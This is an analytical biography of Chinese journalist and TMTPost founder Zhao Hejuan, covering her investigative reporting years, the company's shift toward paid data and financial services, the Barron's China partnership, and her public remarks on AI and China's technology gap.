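# Zhao Hejuan: from business reporter to founder of TMTPost

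## What did Zhao Hejuan report on before she founded a company?

Zhao Hejuan (赵何娟), also known as Jany Hejuan Zhao, is a Chinese journalist who worked for three business news organisations before 2012. Her biographies connect those years with telecoms, through her book about hidden dealings in that industry, known in English as *The Invisible Thief*. She founded the technology and business news company TMTPost (钛媒体) in December 2012. She was still its chairperson and chief executive when she spoke at its 2026 T-EDGE innovation conference, according to TMTPost's *赵何娟：泡沫被视为硅谷常态*.

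### Business magazines in the 2000s

The Chinese party-state controls nearly every part of the country's media, but for much of the 2000s a business magazine could investigate fraud and bribery in some detail, even when officials were involved. Hu Shuli is the editor most closely associated with this kind of work. In April 2010 she told a conference in Hong Kong that Westerners were wrong to picture the Chinese media as a single state-run block, according to JMSC's *IMC* (2010), a bulletin from the University of Hong Kong's journalism school.

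An article about the refrigerator maker Kelon is an example of the genre. Kelon's chairman, Gu Chujun, had risen over almost 15 years from entry-level technician to owner of several large appliance companies. In July 2005 the authorities arrested him and accused him of embezzlement and fraud, among other things. Reporters then worked to trace how the money had moved. By September, *The dramatic collapse of Kelon chairman Gu Chujun* (Long, Lu et al., 2005) had reported evidence of a series of fraudulent schemes across his companies, including one that involved buying government land on preferential terms.

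Investigating an open question was riskier. In January 2007 the business magazine Caijing (财经) published "Who Owns Luneng?", about the ownership of an energy group in Shandong province. Censors immediately had the article removed from the internet. According to Nieman Reports, a journalism magazine published at Harvard, the newsstand copies were bought by people who wanted to keep others from reading them.

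Hu had founded Caijing in 1998, and its pay was part of what set it apart. According to Asia Sentinel's *Caijing* (2009), when her backers asked her to start the magazine, she wrote down the salaries she meant to pay, which were three times what reporters earned at the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. One of her reporters turned down a "red packet" of cash at his first news conference, according to the same article, and such packets were common enough that his refusal made front-page news. Reporters who depend on these packets have an obvious reason to write kindly about the companies handing them out, so the high salaries helped protect Caijing's reporting from that influence.

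Fortune's *Hu Shuli* credits Hu's editorship for Caijing's later exposés of stock-market manipulation and an official cover-up of the SARS outbreak. In 2007, the year of the Luneng article, Hu received the Louis M. Lyons Award for Conscience and Integrity in Journalism, according to Nieman Reports' *Hu Shuli*. Other publications also reported on corruption. Wang (2010), in *Investigative Journalism and Political Power in China*, examined how five newspapers covered a mass corruption case in the city of Chenzhou between 2004 and 2008.

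### The break at Caijing

In the autumn of 2009 Hu and her business manager, Wu Chuanhui, fell out with the magazine's owner, the Stock Exchange Executive Council (SEEC), and its head, Wang Boming. According to press reports summarised in a leaked cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beijing (2009), Wang put only a small part of the magazine's advertising revenue back into its operating budget, while Hu and Wu wanted to expand online and into multimedia. They also hoped to bring in outside investors, which would have reduced SEEC's control. The diplomats put this summary under a heading that named editorial independence as the core issue. The financial and editorial explanations are compatible, since an owner who controls the budget and the shares also has a good deal of influence over which investigations go ahead.

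One article the embassy summarised predicted that Hu would take most of Caijing's 180 reporters and editors with her. Hu left in November 2009 and founded Caixin (财新), a media group whose magazine was then called Century Weekly.

Caijing continued its investigations after Zhao left. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism, highlighted a later Caijing report by Luo Changping, which traced the corruption cases of several officials to one woman's network. Many of the officials were already in prison. Luo also described two higher-ranking figures who had supported the woman but didn't name them, as is usual in China when an official is senior enough. The group praised the report as highly significant, partly because investigative work had been getting harder for several years.

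### Her years in newsrooms

Zhao worked at both Caijing and Caixin. Columbia Global Centers' *Hejuan Zhao* lists her former employers as "Caixin, Caijing and China CBN". The list is in reverse order. She worked first at China Business News (CBN, 第一财经), a Shanghai business news group, then at Caijing, then at Caixin. The list has no dates or job titles, so it does not show whether she left Caijing with Hu in November 2009 or moved to Caixin later.

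Zhao studied at Central South University and took a master's degree at Tongji University in Shanghai. Boao Forum for Asia's *ZHAO Hejuan* (2016), a speaker biography for a conference of political and business leaders, also lists the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business but gives no year. She was a visiting scholar at Columbia University in New York from 2011 to 2012, at its journalism school according to the Boao biography.

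Caixin did not exist before the end of 2009, and Zhao founded TMTPost in December 2012, with her stay at Columbia in between. She therefore cannot have worked as a reporter at Caixin for much more than three years, and it was probably less than two if she stopped reporting when she went to New York.

Her investigative reputation seems to rest on that short period. The best evidence is a remark by Yang Rui, who hosted an English-language talk show on Chinese state television for two decades and joined TMTPost in May 2020 to run its international affairs. Explaining his decision, he praised Zhao's "outstanding track record of an investigative reporter at Caixin Media", as quoted on the company's own website in *A TV Legend and Myth, Yang Rui, Joins TMTPost* (Sun, 2020). Yang was a new partner complimenting his boss, so he was hardly neutral about the quality of her reporting. His remark is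 better evidence that she did it at Caixin, because he had no evident reason to prefer Caixin to Caijing, which was the more celebrated name for most of the 2000s.

According to the Boao biography, Zhao was also "Journalist of the Year" at Southern Weekly, a newspaper known for its own investigations, and a finalist for an annual award for business investigative reports "in Africa". The biography doesn't explain the odd reference to Africa. It gives no year or article title for either prize, so they don't help identify what she wrote.

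By 2018, exposés of government institutions had all but disappeared from mainland China, and the investigations that remained were often limited to companies and individual wrongdoers, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Editor’s Pick*. Zhao had left reporting for business in 2012, when controls on the press were already visibly tightening, though her biographies do not give this as a reason.

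### How the ringtone business worked

Her book describes an industry from the years before most people had smartphones. Phone users paid small sums for ringtones, ringback tones (the music a caller hears while waiting for an answer), jokes, wallpapers and games. Outside companies supplied most of these and sold them through the mobile operators. The largest operator by far was state-controlled China Mobile.

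Record companies had good reason to want a part in it. Li (2006) reported in the China Daily article *Music on the move* that Wang Zhongjun, president of the entertainment company Huayi Brothers, was struggling to make money from records because of piracy and falling sales. But when a song was sold through the phone network, the operator could charge for it on the customer's phone account.

One of the outside companies, A8, described its business in a draft stock-exchange listing document in 2008. It serves here as an example of how the trade as a whole worked, with no suggestion of wrongdoing. Amateur musicians uploaded songs to A8's website, and Chinese and international record labels licensed theirs to the company. A8 turned the songs into ringtones, ringback tones and music that customers could dial up and listen to, and offered them to phone users over the operators' networks. The operator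 usually collected the customer's payment, kept a share and passed the rest to the company that supplied the service, which then paid whoever owned the song.

This left the supplier in a very weak position. In 2007 about 86.3% of A8's revenue came from its work with China Mobile and 13.4% from its work with China Unicom, the second operator. A8 warned investors that it could not be sure of renewing its agreements with them. If either dropped it, A8 had no other operator of similar size to turn to.

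This left room for bribery. A China Mobile manager with a say over renewals could wipe out roughly six-sevenths of such a company's revenue by declining to sign. The supplier therefore had reason to pay a good deal to keep him friendly, and he would lose no money of his own by renewing, since the contract belonged to his employer. Suppliers also had reason to pay whoever chose the songs at the top of the customer's phone menu or agreed how the revenue was split. A manager could also benefit without taking cash, by steering business to a company in which a friend or relative held shares, and an outsider looking at the contract would see nothing wrong with it.

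China Mobile ran its music service through a branch called the Wireless Music Base, which dealt directly with record labels and other copyright owners. In a profile published some time after the events described below, Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, put the branch's revenue at more than 20 billion yuan (about $3.2 billion) a year for three years running. The figure may be too high, since Huawei was writing a flattering profile of a customer, but even half that revenue would have made the person in charge of the service very important to the music business.

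In early 2010 that person was Li Xiangdong. One day in March he met an auditor from the National Audit Office, which checks the accounts of state bodies and state companies, at an office in Chengdu, and by the next day he had disappeared. According to Caixin's *The Rise and Flight of China's Ringtone Lord* (2010), published that April, he apparently took an early-morning flight to Shenzhen and later fled abroad, and one source said he had taken a large sum of money with him. The auditor's visit and Li's sudden departure don't prove bribery, but they cast suspicion on a position in which one official controlled companies' only access to hundreds of millions of customers.

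Another China Mobile executive had got into trouble before Li that winter. On December 26, 2009, Xinhua, the state news agency, announced a criminal case against Zhang Chunjiang, the company's deputy general manager and party secretary, for unspecified "serious alleged violations." As with Kelon, reporters then looked into the relationships behind the official announcement. In *Old Chums and a Troubled Telecom Chief*, published in Century Weekly in February, Shen and Wang (2010) suggested that an old college friend of Zhang's, who had become a successful telecoms executive after a spell in prison, may have contributed to his downfall.

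Neither story can safely be attributed to Zhao, although both ran at Caixin, on the subject of her book, when she most likely worked there. The Zhang article carries the names of Shen Hu and Wang Heyan, and the English version of the Li article has no byline. Zhao may well have covered China Mobile's troubles in 2010, but her biographies do not identify any of her articles by title.

### The claims made for *The Invisible Thief*

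The book is therefore the main evidence of what she reported on, but descriptions of it differ. The Boao biography calls it "a collection of investigative reports in business and finance". Columbia Global Centers describes it as a book about the "shocking inside trade of China's telecom companies during the mobile internet boom", where "inside trade" presumably means backroom deals rather than insider trading. The descriptions could both be accurate if the book collects her earlier articles and most of them were about telecoms.

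Boao and Columbia also call the book a best-seller, but give no sales figures, publisher or year of publication. World Economic Forum's *Zhao Hejuan* calls it "popular". The Columbia and World Economic Forum texts describe TMTPost in almost the same words, including the phrase "network of innovative information, people and ideas". They very probably both come from one text supplied by Zhao or her company, as speaker biographies usually do. The book may have sold well, but the only evidence so far is publicity material.

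According to the World Economic Forum's bolder version, the book revealed these dealings for the first time. That is hard to accept as stated, because suspected corruption at the top of China Mobile was in the news from December 2009, and the flight of its head of music from April 2010. Unless the book came out before those reports, the public had already heard of the matter. If the book collects investigative reports, as Boao says, at least some of what it revealed had probably been published already, possibly under her own name. Her articles may still have been the first to expose particular deals, or hers may have been the first book on the subject. Checking either would take the original Chinese articles, with their dates and bylines.

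## How did she build TMTPost, and what kind of business is it?

Zhao started TMTPost with Liu Xiangming in December 2012. The company's articles mostly call her the founder, but some call them both co-founders. Its Chinese name means "titanium media", and it covers technology, media and telecoms. Zhao already knew telecoms well.

Zhao's reason for leaving reporting is not entirely clear. She discussed her years as a reporter in a December 2016 TMTPost interview, reposted by NetEase as *An Interview With Hejuan Zhao*, but did not explain why she stopped. She said she used to be sarcastic about Huawei's aggressive selling in Africa, and that its founder, Ren Zhengfei, put her on a "blacklist" for a while. This may explain the puzzling mention of Africa in her Boao biography. Running a company had since led her to admire Huawei for growing over many years without, by her account, outside investors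 or a stock-market listing.

Outside writers supplied some of what TMTPost published. On its fifth anniversary, the site credited its success to in-depth original articles and partnerships with "elite authors". It still takes submissions, and in December 2026 it ran an essay on Warren Buffett by a contributor using a pen name. Little is on record about its first articles.

Liu's role in the company is also hard to determine. In 2017, he and Zhao were to ask the questions in its first two paid courses. He is associated with ITValue, a network for corporate IT executives, which TMTPost still listed among its brands in December 2026. It is unclear when ITValue joined the company or who owned it before.

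### What a private news site may report

Chinese rules reserve original news reporting for a fairly small group of organisations. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the main rules for websites in 2017. They define news as reports and commentary on public affairs, including politics, the economy, the military and foreign affairs, and on sudden events. A website needs a permit to publish any of this. Only established news organisations, companies they control and bodies under the propaganda authorities can get a permit for original reporting, and private investors may not take part in the reporting or editing. Other sites can apply to republish articles from approved outlets. Rules from 2005 already imposed much the same restrictions when Zhao started her company.

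The economy is on the list, so the rules would bar much business journalism if taken literally, but they left more room in practice. Li Sipan, who spent over a decade at the Southern Media Group, recalls in GIJN's *Veteran Reporter Li Sipan on Censorship, the Great Firewall* that online outlets began producing original journalism around 2014, when the mobile internet had created a huge appetite for it. But she thinks most licensed institutions now act as party mouthpieces, while those that want to report have largely lost their government sources. She also says the number of accredited journalists fell by nearly a quarter between 2014 and 2022.

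It is unclear whether TMTPost holds any permit. Pekingnology's *Dow Jones partners with Chinese media outlet, says partner TMTPost* notes that people in China do not consider it part of the state media. The rules mattered a great deal for Zhao, whose best-known reports, according to the same article, included one on corruption at the country's drug regulator. A private website that investigated officials taking bribes would be doing reporting that the state reserves for licensed organisations. Product launches, funding rounds and industry analysis were much safer subjects.

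A July 2026 article gives some idea of how the site now handles such a subject. On July 24 the Communist Party's disciplinary commission announced an investigation of Fang Xinghai, a former vice-chairman of the securities regulator. Two days later TMTPost published a commentary by a journalist who had once interviewed him, reflecting on his generation of financial officials who had returned from abroad. As with Kelon's chairman in 2005, the article followed an official notice, but this one was a reminiscence. One commentary isn't enough to show what the site would refuse to publish.

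### From free news to paid knowledge

TMTPost's news was free, and by 2016 Zhao thought this could not last. She told her interviewer that the company could not compete with Toutiao, Baidu and Tencent, the platforms that distribute news to most Chinese readers. Its readership was narrow, and without paying users it would "certainly decline". Advertisers who just want a large audience will go to the platforms, so a specialist site has to charge either its readers or the companies that want to reach those readers in particular.

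Her answer was a subscription service called Pro, due to open in January 2017 after what she described as three years of preparation. It offered professional investors and technology entrepreneurs data, exclusive analysis and a way to meet each other. More than 800 people signed up in the first three days, against a target of 1,000 paying users in a month. The number might have been higher without problems with the sign-up form. Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security software company Qihoo 360, failed several times to register on his phone and then scolded her about it. According to TMTPost's records, more people had failed to register than had succeeded, and the company closed sign-up for a day to fix the problem.

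The 800 people signed up before they could see the product, so the figure is better evidence of Zhao's standing among technology investors than of demand for the service. She gave no price, and TMTPost does not seem to have reported how many subscribers stayed. Pro was still on the website's menu in late 2026.

TMTPost made a second attempt in November 2017. At its first press conference in five years, it announced that it would turn from a technology news outlet into a provider of "tech knowledge and data", and launched a line of paid courses called 72 Questions. The name came from Zhao's rule that her staff prepare at least 72 questions before an interview. A year's subscription to one course cost 199 yuan (about $30), and short classes cost 9.9 yuan each. Piero Scaruffi, who wrote *A History of Silicon Valley*, taught one of the first courses, and a former president of HP China taught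 another, on managing sales teams.

At those prices the courses needed a lot of customers. TMTPost claimed 30 million subscribers at the time. If one in a thousand had bought a course, the company would have taken in about 6 million yuan before paying the teachers. That would have helped a small publisher, but it was hardly enough to build the global technology knowledge base the company said it wanted.

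### Who put money into it?

Zhao said in the 2016 interview that the company had "just raised a modest sum" that year, enough to pay for several years of growth. She did not name the investors or the amount. Some colleagues wanted her to publicise the deal, as other new media companies did, but she disliked the idea. She said that as a reporter she had seen too many heavily funded companies disappear almost overnight, and that she cared more about cash flow.

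Investors had suggested that she set up a fund, a start-up incubator or an exchange for shares in private companies. She turned these ideas down as a poor fit, though TMTPost did buy stakes in a few related start-ups. She would welcome a stock-market listing one day but was not working towards one.

The China New Media Development Zone has also announced a partnership with the company. According to TMTPost, the two would cooperate "with government's guidance" on strategic investment, conferences and start-up contests. The "strategic investment" could mean that the zone bought shares in TMTPost, or that the two planned to invest in other companies together. In an article for its twelfth anniversary, TMTPost (2024) thanked "all the investors" without naming any. The company's ownership therefore remains largely unknown, including how much Zhao and Liu hold.

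### ChainDD and the English edition

During the cryptocurrency boom, TMTPost spun off ChainDD (链得得), with Zhao as founder and chief executive. Columbia Global Centers describes it as a platform for blockchain news and research, with a market database and a rating service. ChainDD was based in Beijing but opened a North American head office in Manhattan in 2018 and held its first summit in New York, according to TMTPost's *2018 CHAINSIGHTS Blockchain Leadership Summit to be held in New York*.

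That October, ChainDD won a prize for "Social Impact & Investment Innovation" at a corporate responsibility summit held at the United Nations headquarters. TMTPost's *ChainDD Wins Social Impact & Investment Innovation Award in UN's HQ* (2018) emphasizes the location, but the summit was not necessarily a UN event, and the announcement does not make clear who gave the prize. The company's later article about Yang Rui dates the award to "early 2018", which must be a mistake.

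In January 2019 ChainDD launched a wallet, an app in which people keep their cryptocurrency. It claimed that its news app had more than 2 million registered users, a figure that CryptoGlobe's *Blockchain News App ChainDD Launches Market Insight Focused Cryptocurrency Wallet* (2019) took from a press release. The wallet put ChainDD in an awkward position, because it reported on cryptocurrencies and rated projects while offering a product that would do better if more people held them. TMTPost still listed ChainDD among its brands in December 2026, but the menu link to ChainDD's website, which had been there in October, was gone.

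Zhao also unveiled an English edition in 2018, as a separate version of the site. The company had already been publishing articles translated by an outside agency for at least two years. Under the English announcement of 72 Questions, a reader commented in Chinese that the English could be better.

Zhao spent the next two years looking for someone to run the international side. She wanted a person who understood the media and could work across cultures, and one headhunter called her standards "very high". In May 2020 she chose Yang Rui, who left the state broadcaster CGTN three years before he could have retired. He was to turn TMTPost into an "independent Internet media recognized by the world", as Sun put it. Jeffrey Lehman, vice-chancellor of New York University Shanghai, said the company had gained "instant credibility" in the English-speaking world. Yang brought recognition and contacts,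 but it is doubtful whether a former state television presenter would persuade foreign readers of the company's independence.

### The plan to become "China's Bloomberg"

In 2020 TMTPost also set out to become a financial news company and "China's Bloomberg". Bloomberg earns most of its money by renting data terminals to banks and investment firms, so it depends much less on advertising than a news site does. Its journalists help to make the terminals worth the price. The introduction to Zhao's 2016 interview had already mentioned Bloomberg (misspelt as "Bloomsburg") among American services for which professionals paid tens of thousands of dollars.

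TMTPost needed people who knew finance for its move into the field. On January 17, 2022, it appointed Zhang Yong executive president, in charge of operations and management. He had been general manager of Cailianshe, a financial news service, and had earlier run CBNWeekly and the news site Qdaily and helped found The Economic Observer. According to *Renowned Financial News Veteran Zhang Yong Joins TMTPost* (Chan, 2022), Zhao presented his arrival as important progress in the move.

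Four months later the company opened a South China headquarters. Zhao told Li (2022) that she wanted to break down the barrier between the primary market, where young companies raise money from investors, and the secondary market, where people trade shares in listed ones. TMTPost had spent ten years writing about start-ups and their backers. Some of those start-ups were now listed or hoped to be, and people who bought their shares might pay for TMTPost's knowledge of the companies. Guangdong and Hainan provinces alone had 807 companies listed on mainland exchanges and 297 in Hong Kong.

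By the end of 2024, the company had opened offices in Hong Kong and Silicon Valley. It had also begun some English articles with a new name, AsianFin. Others, including one from April 2025, still began with "TMTPOST", so AsianFin seems to have been an additional name rather than a replacement.

### Zhao as publisher of Barron's China

The best-known name associated with TMTPost's financial business is Barron's, an American investment magazine. Dow Jones, which also publishes The Wall Street Journal, has published it since 1921. China bars foreign companies from owning internet news services there, so a foreign title that wants a Chinese website needs a local partner.

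Barron's first Chinese partner was Caijing, Zhao's old employer. In December 2018, Barron's (2018) announced a ten-year deal for Caijing to publish its articles in Chinese, first on the messaging service WeChat and later on a website and in print. The deal should have lasted until 2028. The Portugal News (2025) reported that TMTPost was taking over, but it named the earlier partner as Caixin, evidently confusing the two magazines.

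TMTPost announced its own agreement with Dow Jones on April 8, 2025 and said that Zhao would be the publisher of the Chinese edition. TMTPost (2025) already called her the publisher when she spoke at a summit in Hong Kong that month. The website opened on June 28.

The terms of the partnership are unclear. As Pekingnology pointed out that summer, the April announcement didn't explain how editing would work or whether TMTPost was licensing articles from Barron's. It also gave no price or duration. TMTPost called it a joint announcement, but Dow Jones did not appear to have publicised it. The partnership still looks genuine, because the announcement quoted Dow Jones's chief executive, Almar Latour, who had also spoken for Barron's when it signed with Caijing. But it is impossible to say how much control Zhao has over what appears under the Barron's name.

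Besides translation, the plans included annual conferences in Asia and a set of rankings. In October 2026 Barron's China published the results of its "China Value List", which covers companies, business leaders and investment firms. Applications and review took nearly five months, according to TMTPost's *以财务真相、资本效率与行业定义权重估中国核心资产，2026巴伦中国价值榜单全球启动*. The organisers say they judged companies only on their fundamentals, using measures such as return on invested capital (the profit a company earns on the money put into it). They also promised roadshows in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Hong Kong, with private meetings between companies and large investors.

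The article doesn't say whether anyone pays to enter, to use the Barron's name afterwards or to join a roadshow. Publishers of business rankings often charge for these. If Barron's China does, part of its income would come from the companies it ranks.

### What it sells, and to whom

In 2022 TMTPost named four main businesses, the first of which was media. Most of its articles are free, so its customers are largely companies that want its readers' attention. BMW, for example, supported TMTPost's 2024 conference and helped with the travel and filming for TMTPost's anniversary series. The website also advertises "brand services" to companies and separate services to governments. Companies sponsor its events too.

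TMTPost's second business was selling data on technology stocks to people who invest in them. It added stock news, industry reports and lessons for investors. On the 2026 website, the main product of this kind is a VIP service called Kegubao (科股宝), whose name refers to technology shares.

The third was an expert network, a business that charges clients to talk to specialists such as engineers and former managers. The clients are usually investors, consultants and companies entering a new market. A fund considering buying shares in a battery maker, for example, might pay for an hour with someone who used to run a battery factory. TMTPost has a separate website for its network but has not announced how many experts or clients it has.

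The last, "technology IP & creative product service", is the vaguest, and Chan's article gives no example or customer for it. In Chinese business, IP usually means a brand, character or story that a company can turn into products, so this was probably a mixture of merchandise and creative work for technology brands. It may have grown out of the "lifestyle" business that Zhao mentioned in 2016.

How much each business earns is unknown, because TMTPost's announcements give no figures for revenue, profit or staff. Zhao called revenue "quite satisfactory" in 2016, which is too vague to show how much the company earned. TMTPost has published more audience figures, but they are hard to compare. It claimed 30 million subscribers and a billion article reads a month in November 2017, then more than 150 million readers less than a year later. The subscriber figure combined its website, app and social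 media accounts, so it may count the same person several times. In 2026 the company invites contributors on its website to share their ideas with ten million users, or perhaps tens of millions, since the Chinese phrase is imprecise.

Judged against its 2020 aim, the company has changed considerably from the news site it was in 2012, but it is still far from matching Bloomberg. It now has several things an investor might pay for: the stock service, the expert network, databases of start-ups and investment firms, and the Barron's name. Bloomberg's terminals cover most of the world's financial markets and are part of a trader's daily work, while TMTPost's data products mainly cover technology companies and Chinese start-ups.

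The bigger difference is probably who pays. TMTPost sells services both to investors and to the companies they invest in, and its website has a form for start-ups seeking coverage next to one for start-ups seeking funding. Nothing suggests that clients can buy a favourable article, but taking fees from companies it covers puts TMTPost under the kind of pressure that Caijing's high salaries helped its reporters resist.

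## What does she do as a conference host and public speaker?

Zhao interviews guests at TMTPost's events, gives speeches, and summarizes the guests' remarks for her readers. The events bring together the companies TMTPost writes about and the investors who might back them.

### "Talk to China"

"Talk to China" was a session that TMTPost ran at other organisers' trade fairs. According to Sun, writing for TMTPost in May 2020, it debuted in October 2019 at the Smart City Expo World Congress in Barcelona. In early 2020 TMTPost took it to CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas. Sun also claimed that TMTPost had been the only Chinese media partner of CES for three years running. A media partner usually promotes a fair in return for access or a place on the programme, so the claim doesn't show how many people attended the sessions. Sun named no speakers or hosts, so Zhao's own part in them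 is unclear.

### How T-EDGE reached Stanford

TMTPost's annual conference, T-EDGE, has sometimes covered subjects early. In February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old, Zhao recalled that the computer scientist Zhang Hongjiang had given a talk about it at T-EDGE and predicted that it would become hugely popular.

In September 2025 TMTPost held its first Silicon Valley summit, at Stanford University. By its own count, more than 400 people came, including John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Gary Gensler, a former head of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. For 2026 TMTPost made the summit part of T-EDGE. According to its announcement that November, *钛媒体硅谷峰会震撼开启*, it organised the Stanford programme with NextFin.AI, a financial news platform built on AI agents, and expected about 400 people again.

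The Stanford programme took place in California on December 5, and TMTPost showed it online from 2 p.m. on December 6, Beijing time. The company called this a live broadcast, but the two halves began at 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. in California, so viewers were most likely watching recordings from earlier in the day.

The Beijing programme opened on the morning of December 7, with Zhao speaking by video link from Silicon Valley and her co-founder Liu Xiangming on stage. TMTPost was publishing remarks from Zhao and other morning speakers by early that afternoon, which confirms that the opening took place. The best guide to the later Beijing sessions is the timetable in TMTPost's *从硅谷到北京，双城智能大迁移*.

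### The 2026 programme

The Stanford panels covered AI in medicine, software agents at work, the cost of AI infrastructure and who should govern the technology. Anu Bradford, a Columbia law professor who studies how governments regulate technology companies, was scheduled to speak on the governance panel.

Zhao's own slot was JanyTalk, which TMTPost describes as her in-depth finance podcast. For the Stanford edition, she was scheduled to appear with He Wenwu of the Chinese company Feidu (飞渡科技) to discuss whether anyone can build a general-purpose "world model", an AI system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change.

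Eight start-ups were chosen from several hundred applicants for a demonstration show alongside the afternoon talks. Venture capitalists and industry experts were there to give feedback and discuss investment. TMTPost also planned a private dinner for 50 to 60 speakers, researchers and investors, which may have been more useful than the panels for anyone seeking a deal.

The first afternoon in Beijing was for logistics and manufacturing. *我们把2026 T-EDGE创新大会所有的议程蒸馏成这26个问题* collects the blunt questions that TMTPost likes to give its panels. The logistics panel had to consider whether truck drivers would retire faster than AI replaced them. A panel of finance executives had to discuss why a company would still need them at the table once AI did the bookkeeping. The founder of a company that promotes "digital employees" was to ask whether 2027 would be the last year with normal human colleagues.

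TMTPost set aside the morning of December 8 for AI in film, health care and education, and the afternoon for an investment summit. The summit's panels covered selling hardware abroad and starting software companies, including one-person companies. The conference was to close with a second demonstration show and the EDGE Awards, TMTPost's technology prizes.

### Her own views on AI

Zhao has worried for years that China underestimates how far it is behind. In *Beware of the Widening Gap in the AI Field* (Zhao, 2023), she described quitting a group chat after a scholar called the technological split between China and the United States "not a big deal at all". She wrote that the success of Chinese start-ups in facial recognition had created an illusion that the country was level with the West or even ahead. Meanwhile, a London laboratory had produced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of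 proteins, and an American one had produced ChatGPT. She thought the remedy was openness, with Chinese scientists and companies going abroad to learn from others.

She made the argument at greater length in a speech to business-school alumni, published in May 2024 as *TMTPost CEO* (Zhao, 2024). She objected to measuring the gap between China and the United States by how quickly Chinese companies copied each American model. She argued that China might not build anything like GPT-5, OpenAI's next model at the time, within a decade if it were never released, but might match it within two or three years if it were. The headline, which said China was ten years behind the United States, oversimplified her guess at how long China would take to make such an advance on its own.

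She also disputed the common view that a shortage of chips was China's main problem, arguing that data was just as serious a problem. A scientist who advised the national weather service had told her that almost all of its historical records were useless for AI, because nobody had organised them into a form that computers could use. She added that China had only about a fifth as many top AI researchers as the United States in 2022.

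Her estimate of two or three years now looks too pessimistic. The South China Morning Post reported that by June 2026 Chinese laboratories were releasing models that "trail closely behind" American ones. Her ten-year estimate can't be checked, because American companies kept releasing new models for others to learn from. Some Chinese developers still share her basic worry. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

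In the same speech, Zhao doubted that AI would transform whole industries that year. If a factory needs a system that works 90% of the time, she said, one that works 89% is not good enough to spread quickly. For the same reason, she did not expect China's huge market to be much of an advantage in the short term.

Her remarks about her own industry are less specific. Later in 2024 she told the magazine Global Woman Leader that large language models had become "pivotal" to the media's evolution, and that a media leader had to understand the models' effects beyond writing and distributing articles. Sun (2024), in *TMTPost Founder Jany Hejuan Zhao Makes the “Top Ten Women CEOs in China” List*, quoted the interview but gave no example of how TMTPost used the models.

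### Does she have a position on AI safety?

Zhao has commented on AI governance, but she does not seem to have spoken directly about AI safety, such as whether people could lose control of very capable systems. Her clearest remark about rules came at the end of the 2024 speech. She wanted China to innovate more boldly, even if that meant "taking a break in AI governance, norms, and ethical frameworks". She did not say which rules she would suspend or for how long. In context, she was complaining about imitation and timidity, but the remark does put speed ahead of regulation.

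In April 2025, at the World Internet Conference's Asia-Pacific summit in Hong Kong, she spoke about how technology, cities and civilisation shape one another. She said that steam power had built textile towns and the car had built Detroit, and that the decline of America's Rust Belt was a warning to cities that stop innovating. Her modern example was Hangzhou, whose profile rose when the local AI company DeepSeek became famous worldwide within weeks.

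She also praised the related idea of government as an online service, citing a platform in Zhejiang province that offers more than 3,600 services. She then put the cost of data breaches at over $6 trillion a year. According to TMTPost, she stressed the urgency of "robust AI governance" and noted that China is actively helping to write the rules. Her concern was data security, which is only a small part of what AI safety researchers study.

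She may have changed her mind in the year between, since DeepSeek's success made catching up look less urgent. Her audience may also explain the difference. Zhuang Rongwen, whose Cyberspace Administration licenses news websites, gave a keynote at the same summit, so a private publisher had good reason to speak well of Chinese regulation there.

### What she reported from Stanford

Zhao opened T-EDGE 2026 mostly by summarizing what other people had told her audience at Stanford. In TMTPost's *赵何娟：泡沫被视为硅谷常态* (2026), she reported that several investors regarded bubbles as normal and thought Silicon Valley kept growing because it tolerated them. Several guests expected the next trillion-dollar field to be "physical AI", which acts in the real world through machines such as robots. Others expected the makers of large language models to move into drug development, and the leading ones had already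 started.

The guests had money at stake in some of these predictions, so their forecasts were not neutral, though they may still be right. Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's research laboratory X, was among those betting on physical AI, and he is developing a robotics start-up, according to TMTPost's own announcement. Investors also have an obvious reason to defend bubbles, since high prices help them sell their shares.

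Zhao also reported the view that the AI race has two routes, with the United States stronger at advancing the technology and attracting the best researchers, and China better at turning AI into products and getting more people to use it. She did not name the guests who held this view. The distinction was already familiar by then, as Campbell (2026) had drawn it in January in the Time magazine article *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future*.

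According to her summary, a country's route determines how it approaches regulation, and governments should talk to each other to find what the two routes have in common. She did not explain the connection. One possible explanation is that a country whose companies build the most powerful models has to decide how to test them and whether to restrict their release, while regulators in a country trying to get AI into every shop and hospital will probably spend more time on faulty products, false information and personal data.

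The division is too neat, since both countries do both. It also leaves out the European Union, which has written some of the world's most detailed technology laws and is the subject of Bradford's best-known book, *The Brussels Effect*. In 2024 Zhao warned against relying on China's strength in applications before its basic technology was good enough. Her 2026 summary doesn't show whether she has dropped that objection, because she was reporting her guests' opinion.

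### Honours

The Boao Forum for Asia named Zhao a Young Leader in 2016, and in 2018 the newspaper Global Times put her among the ten outstanding women in China's economy, according to Columbia Global Centers. Global Woman Leader included her in its "Top 10 Women CEOs in China" for 2024, along with the chief executives of the Hong Kong stock exchange and Yum China, which runs KFC in the country. The magazine also put her on the cover of its October issue.

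### Reporting on the companies that come to its events

TMTPost also gives prizes to companies of the kind it reports on, which is one of several ways its events could affect its journalism. A conference needs well-known speakers and sponsors every year. If TMTPost publishes a damaging article about a robot maker in March, the company may decline to speak at or sponsor the conference in December. An editor who knows the conference list may choose a different story without being told to.

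The logistics panel at T-EDGE 2026 shows how close the two sides can be. TMTPost planned it with G7 Yiliu, a logistics technology company that it calls a partner, and gave the company's founder a separate talk. TMTPost disclosed the joint planning in its preview, but not whether either company paid the other. "Partner" could mean a sponsor, or just a company that helped find speakers.

TMTPost then reports on what its speakers say. After its ITValue Summit in September 2026, it published *滴普科技赵杰辉：企业AI的核心在自进化的语义底座*, an article on a talk by Zhao Jiehui of the business software company Deepexi. The headline is his opinion of what matters most in corporate AI. Readers can see that he was speaking at an event, but an article like this gives a company's argument a wide audience without a reporter testing it.

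Publishers still have good reasons to run conferences. They give journalists access to people who might otherwise ignore them, and a public panel can be awkward for the companies on it. The T-EDGE programme listed several robotics companies, along with a consultant who was due to argue that most makers of humanoid robots had found no real way to sell them to consumers. There is no evidence that TMTPost has sold a prize or held back criticism of a conference partner in its reporting.

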